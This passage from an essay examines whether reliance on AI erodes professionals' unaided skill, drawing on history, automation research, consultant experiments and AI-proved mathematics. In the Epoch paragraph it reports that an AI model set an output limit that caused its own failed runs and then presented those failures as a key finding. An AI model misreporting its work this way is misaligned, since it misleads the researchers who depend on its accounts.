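Something similar happened in the United States between 1850 and the early twentieth century. Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo (2014) found that craft workers' share of manufacturing jobs fell, while the shares of machine operatives and white-collar workers grew. Across the economy, the share of low-skilled jobs fell and the share of highly skilled jobs rose. Braverman's description fits the craft workers in those factories much better than it fits the American workforce as a whole.

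This gives some support to the view that people will move to more skilled work when AI takes over the simpler parts. However, Katz and Margo classified people by occupation and did not test what they could do. The people who took the new jobs were also often not those who had lost the old jobs. A craftsman whose trade disappeared gained little from the growing demand for clerks and managers.

The analogy also depends on people remaining better than machines at the new work. A nineteenth-century machine that replaced a craft worker could not do the factory's accounts. Today's AI can help with both drafting and accounting, and can learn new tasks much faster than a factory could install new machinery. The mix of jobs may still shift towards skilled human work, but we can't be sure of that from the historical record.

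### Which conditions protected skill?

The aircraft factory, the weapons laboratories, the classrooms and the board games differed in several ways that could affect whether a community keeps its skills.

| | Practice without the tool | Feedback on people's own work | Number of practitioners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-1011 assembly | Fell when orders fell | Hours recorded for every plane | One factory's workforce | Slower work, from forgetting or other causes |
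| Nuclear weapons design | Could not continue if design stopped | A few tests, then none | Dozens in the United States | Possible loss over generations |
| School calculators | Continued in ordinary lessons | Regular schoolwork and tests | Millions of students | Little sign of harm, except perhaps in one school year |
| Chess and Go | Continued in every tournament | A result after every game | Many players around the world | Better play |

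Both communities that kept or improved their skills continued to practise unaided. Competition probably helps keep people practising, but it can't be essential, since most children learn arithmetic without competing. Good feedback alone is not enough. Lockheed knew how many hours each plane took and could see its workers getting slower, but could not stop them losing experience when there were too few planes to build.

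The number of practitioners matters mostly for recovering a lost skill. If one chess player stops practising, thousands of others can still teach the next generation. When the experts on Fogbank retired, the agency had almost nobody left to ask. But even a large community can lose a skill if everyone adopts the same tool and stops practising at once.

These few cases can't show how much each condition contributes, because they differ in too many other ways. If the Polish doctors did get worse at colonoscopy without AI, some continued practice is not always enough to keep a skill. Besides practising without a computer, chess players have to win without one, and they learn the result the same day.

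Few workplaces that use AI measure and reward unaided skill as competitive games do. A law firm might let its associates draft some contracts alone, but it normally has no reason to compare those drafts with last year's or to reward the associates who wrote the best ones. Players accept a ban on computers because unaided play is the point of the game, but clients pay professionals for the result, so an employer or a licensing body would have to decide that unaided skill was worth testing.

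## Does it matter if unaided skill falls while people with AI do better?

Most professionals, unlike chess players, don't have to perform without a computer. Someone could therefore accept all five premises of the claim and still see nothing to worry about. If lawyers with AI draft better contracts than lawyers used to draft alone, their clients benefit, however well those lawyers could draft without it. Astronomers similarly depend on telescopes, and that doesn't make them worse at their job.

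### Counting the tools

The best-known basis for this reply is *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it counts as part of his mind. If so, taking the notebook away before a test removes part of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

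Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) apply this view to AI in *Position: AI as Part of Self*. They point out that people have always handed memory, calculation and coordination to outside aids, and have often moved on to other mental work rather than declined. Early programmers, for example, wrote machine instructions by hand. Compilers now produce those instructions from more readable code. Few programmers today could write the instructions themselves, but programmers now write far larger programs.

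AI goes further than a compiler because it does a growing share of the expert's own work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would raise the 27 hours tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

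The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of about two. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimates are 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures.

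Even so, AI doesn't have to be perfect for the reply to work. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 contracts, 50 of them with a serious mistake, and the lawyers who check them catch 60 per cent of the mistakes. Clients end up with 20 bad contracts. If a better system makes a serious mistake in only ten, clients are better off even if the lawyers can no longer catch any. But lawyers with the old skill would have let only four through. Lost skill can therefore do harm while results improve, and comparing this year's contracts with last year's wouldn't show it.

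The extended-mind view also comes with conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. He always has it, can consult it easily, trusts what he finds there and agreed with each entry when he wrote it. AI meets these conditions less well, because its supplier can change or withdraw it and the user has not previously considered its answers to new questions. Gutoreva and colleagues add that AI now explains, evaluates and recommends, which earlier tools left to people. They think the danger is "unstructured delegation", and want AI to justify its answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

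### People get the hardest cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants where computers handled normal operation and people supervised the computers. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the most difficult work, including taking over when the plant does something the designers did not foresee. But operators used to stay in practice by running the plant on ordinary days, and automation takes that practice away.

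An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency. People also can't watch a reliable machine attentively for long. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions.

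Bainbridge concluded that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running plants manually, and that later operators would not have those skills. Matthew Schwartz, who caught Claude's errors in a physics calculation, had likewise done such calculations by hand for decades. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because people rarely get to practise taking over.

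Suppose an accountant handles 1,000 cases a year, 20 of them very difficult. If AI takes 950 of the easy ones, the very difficult cases rise from 2 per cent of the accountant's work to 40 per cent, while practice falls by 95 per cent. This assumes the AI correctly identifies the difficult cases. Alarms alert operators to problems in an industrial plant, whereas an LLM may give a confident answer to a case it has misinterpreted, so someone has to notice that the case needs a person.

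Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply to every machine. Lifts once had human operators, but nobody now trains passengers to operate one, because a lift that breaks down can usually stay safely stopped until an engineer arrives. The argument is also weaker if AI becomes better than experts at the difficult cases. Losing unaided skill is most worrying where stopping is dangerous and people can still solve problems that the machine can't.

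### Can people tell when AI is wrong?

Checking someone else's work is often quicker than doing it, so a person with modest skill might still supervise a capable AI. But *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, suggests that supervising AI can go badly even for skilled people. In its experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI helped with 18 tasks but not with a separate problem, given to 373 of the consultants, that was chosen to be too hard for it.

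The consultants had to advise an imaginary company on which of its brands could grow most, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. GPT-4 tended to get it wrong when a consultant simply pasted in the material. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in how to use it.

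| Group | Correct | Average time | Rating of the argument, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants with training did worst, though the gap between them and the other AI group could be due to chance. The graders did not know the correct answer and rated only how clear, coherent and persuasive the advice was. They preferred the AI users' advice even when it was wrong, as would a manager who judged the reports by how well they read.

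Random assignment made the groups about equally able, so these consultants still had the skill but didn't use it. Skill still seems to have helped. Whichever group they were in, consultants who had solved a similar problem alone beforehand were about 11 percentage points more likely to be right, and those in their first year at the firm were about 12 points less likely. The analysis doesn't show whether skill helped people with AI more than people without it.

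The model dates from April 2023, and the researchers tested only one such problem. They expect AI to become able to do tasks like this as models improve. One of the researchers, Ethan Mollick, says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the newest models still have gaps, but that these are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. People who check AI's work may then have fewer mistakes to find, but need more expertise to find them.

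Epoch AI, a research institute, gives AI models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and that staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which a reader who had never run such an experiment might well have believed.

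A month later Epoch tested six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use AI to check work. But the models are improving, and Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough in one try.

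### When the tool fails

Trattner suggests measuring a *tool-removal cost*, the difference between how well people do with a tool and how well they would do at that moment without it. This differs from lost skill. Suppose an analyst scored 60 before getting an AI tool, and now scores 90 with it and 55 without it. Losing the tool would lower the analyst's score by 35 points, but only five of them come from lost skill. If the tool improves and the assisted score rises to 95, an outage would lower the score by 40 points even though the analyst's skill hasn't changed.

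A tool that works 99.9 per cent of the time is unavailable for about nine hours a year, which most offices can wait out. A firm can also pay for a second AI supplier, which is probably cheaper than keeping every employee in practice. The risk of a months-long failure is a reason to preserve the skill in some people, but not in everyone.

Mistakes that many users share are harder to insure against. Suppose 1,000 lawyers each review a contract with the same unusual trap, and each has a 2 per cent chance of missing it. About 20 clients suffer. Now suppose all the lawyers rely on one AI system, which has a 1 per cent chance of being unable to detect that trap. The average falls to ten, but there is now a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 clients suffer and a 99 per cent chance that none do.

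Second opinions are also less useful when both people rely on the same AI. If two doctors each miss 10 per cent of tumours and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given tumour only 1 per cent of the time. If both accept the same AI's reading, the second doctor adds nothing. Using a different AI may help less than expected. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 LLMs and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

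People who can work without AI are therefore useful even if they are less accurate than it is, provided they make different mistakes. On the other hand, once someone notices a shared error, the AI's supplier can correct it for everybody at once, which is faster than teaching 1,000 lawyers to avoid it.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the reply because AI now proves major theorems and a computer can check some of the proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with code in Lean. In Lean, a person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a program checks that each step follows. Mathematicians can then trust the proof without reading it, as long as Lean is sound and the code states the theorem they care about.

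The following month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers and had been open since 1859. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the announcement took four pages and the Lean proof 17 million lines. Someone who read a line a second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to finish it, so people can now know that a theorem is true long before they understand why.

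Checking still takes some mathematical skill. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, quotes Xena's finding that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI had not said otherwise. A reader can notice the gap by understanding both the paper's theorem and the statement in the code, without being able to find the proof. Lean has also had a bug in the part that checks proofs, and a fault of that kind affects all its users.

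Some mathematicians welcome these tools. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses AI to turn research papers into Lean code and says this improves the research. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, think that a careful effort to put all of mathematics into Lean could "enormously expand mathematical exploration and discovery", but that a hasty, careless one would probably do lasting damage.

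Understanding the new proofs takes longer than checking them. Another post that theHigherGeometer quotes says that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts. It predicts that people will come to understand the proofs and write better explanations, but that this will take time. It also mentions someone who asked Claude for a clearer version of one paper and got it. The papers may have been hard to read partly because nobody had asked the AI to write for people.

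The mathematician William Thurston once caused a similar problem, which he described in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In the 1970s he proved theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) so quickly that other mathematicians left the subject. Some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He came to think that people had wanted understanding from him more than answers, and in later work he put more effort into helping others take part. AI could now drive people away from many subjects at once in the same way.

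In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Bessis once announced a theorem on a conference slide and never wrote out the proof, hoping that a young mathematician would do it. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to write it up. If AI proves a theorem in a form nobody can follow, mathematicians may likewise have no incentive to write a proof that people can understand.

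Doctoral students are the most exposed, because they routinely learn by working on fairly easy open problems. They could still work on a problem that AI has solved, just as schoolchildren solve problems with answers at the back of the book, but they would struggle to publish the result. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, say that an LLM can produce a decent result within an hour, so a paper is no longer decisive evidence of ability. They want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. This would reward students for what they understand, which Karamanis's fictional department failed to do when it counted Alice's and Bob's papers.

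Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger among mathematicians, and quotes a warning that without change "there's just no more math in 50 years". But nobody has measured whether mathematics students now know less than earlier ones did.

### How long will human checking be worth paying for?

Much of the disagreement is about the future error rate of AI. Leaving aside harm from a checker's own mistakes, paying someone to check AI's work makes sense when

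p × c × L > C

Here p is the chance that the work contains a serious error, c is the chance that the checker catches it, L is the cost of an error that gets through and C is the cost of the check. Suppose 5 per cent of contracts contain an error that would cost the client $50,000, and a lawyer who charges $300 per check catches 60 per cent of these errors. Each check saves the client $1,500 on average, so it is worth the fee. If AI's error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, the check saves only $150, which is less than it costs. Checking is worth even less if the checker sometimes changes correct work and makes it wrong.

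People who expect METR's trend to continue can therefore argue that checking AI's work is a poor reason to train a lawyer for ten years. Those who doubt it can point to work that computers can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI to be useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train models on problems a computer can mark, but not on choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out who was right.

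However, Kahneman and Klein found experts' intuition least trustworthy in these same conditions. Human judgement may keep its advantage longest in areas where it was never very good, so professions should test how good it is before they build their training around it.

Uncertainty about AI's error rate is a reason to keep training some people. A profession that trains experts it turns out not to need wastes some money. But if it stops training them and AI stops improving on difficult cases, the profession may need a decade or more to recover, and some of the teachers will have retired by then.

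### Which skills does checking need?

If checking work took all the skills that doing it does, a profession that stopped doing the work would lose the ability to check it. The Lean example suggests that checking can take far fewer skills, because software checks each step. But this works only because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a proof. No program can confirm that a contract protects a client or that a diagnosis explains a patient's symptoms.

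Where no such program exists, people may need to have done the work themselves to check it well. The computer science students who used a coding agent were worse at saying what parts of their own code were for, and a reviewer who doesn't know what the parts are for will find it hard to notice a missing one. The senior patent lawyers got better at correcting drafts while using AI, but they had already spent years writing them. A law firm could test this by randomly assigning some trainees to learn by correcting flawed AI drafts and others to spend half that time drafting instead, then giving both groups the same faulty contracts to review.

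### Is understanding worth having for its own sake?

For people who value understanding in itself, error rates can't settle the dispute. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, describes the opposite view, that if only mathematical truth matters, society should give its resources to whatever produces the most of it, whether a person, a computer or a plank of wood. He replies that mathematics is by definition a human practice. That definition alone won't persuade someone who would happily stop funding the practice as long as something else kept producing theorems.

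*On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) offers a more practical answer. Ng, a doctoral student who opposes the use of LLMs, wants to redefine mathematicians as people who seek human understanding of mathematics, give them credit for that, and explain their work better to the public and the government. The proposal implies that mathematicians must persuade others that their understanding is worth paying for. Hogg makes a similar case for astrophysics.

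If they are right, a fall in unaided skill is a loss even if AI never makes mistakes or breaks down. This view is more plausible for mathematics than for reviewing leases or reconciling accounts, where the case for keeping the skill depends on how often AI fails and whether people can fix the failures.
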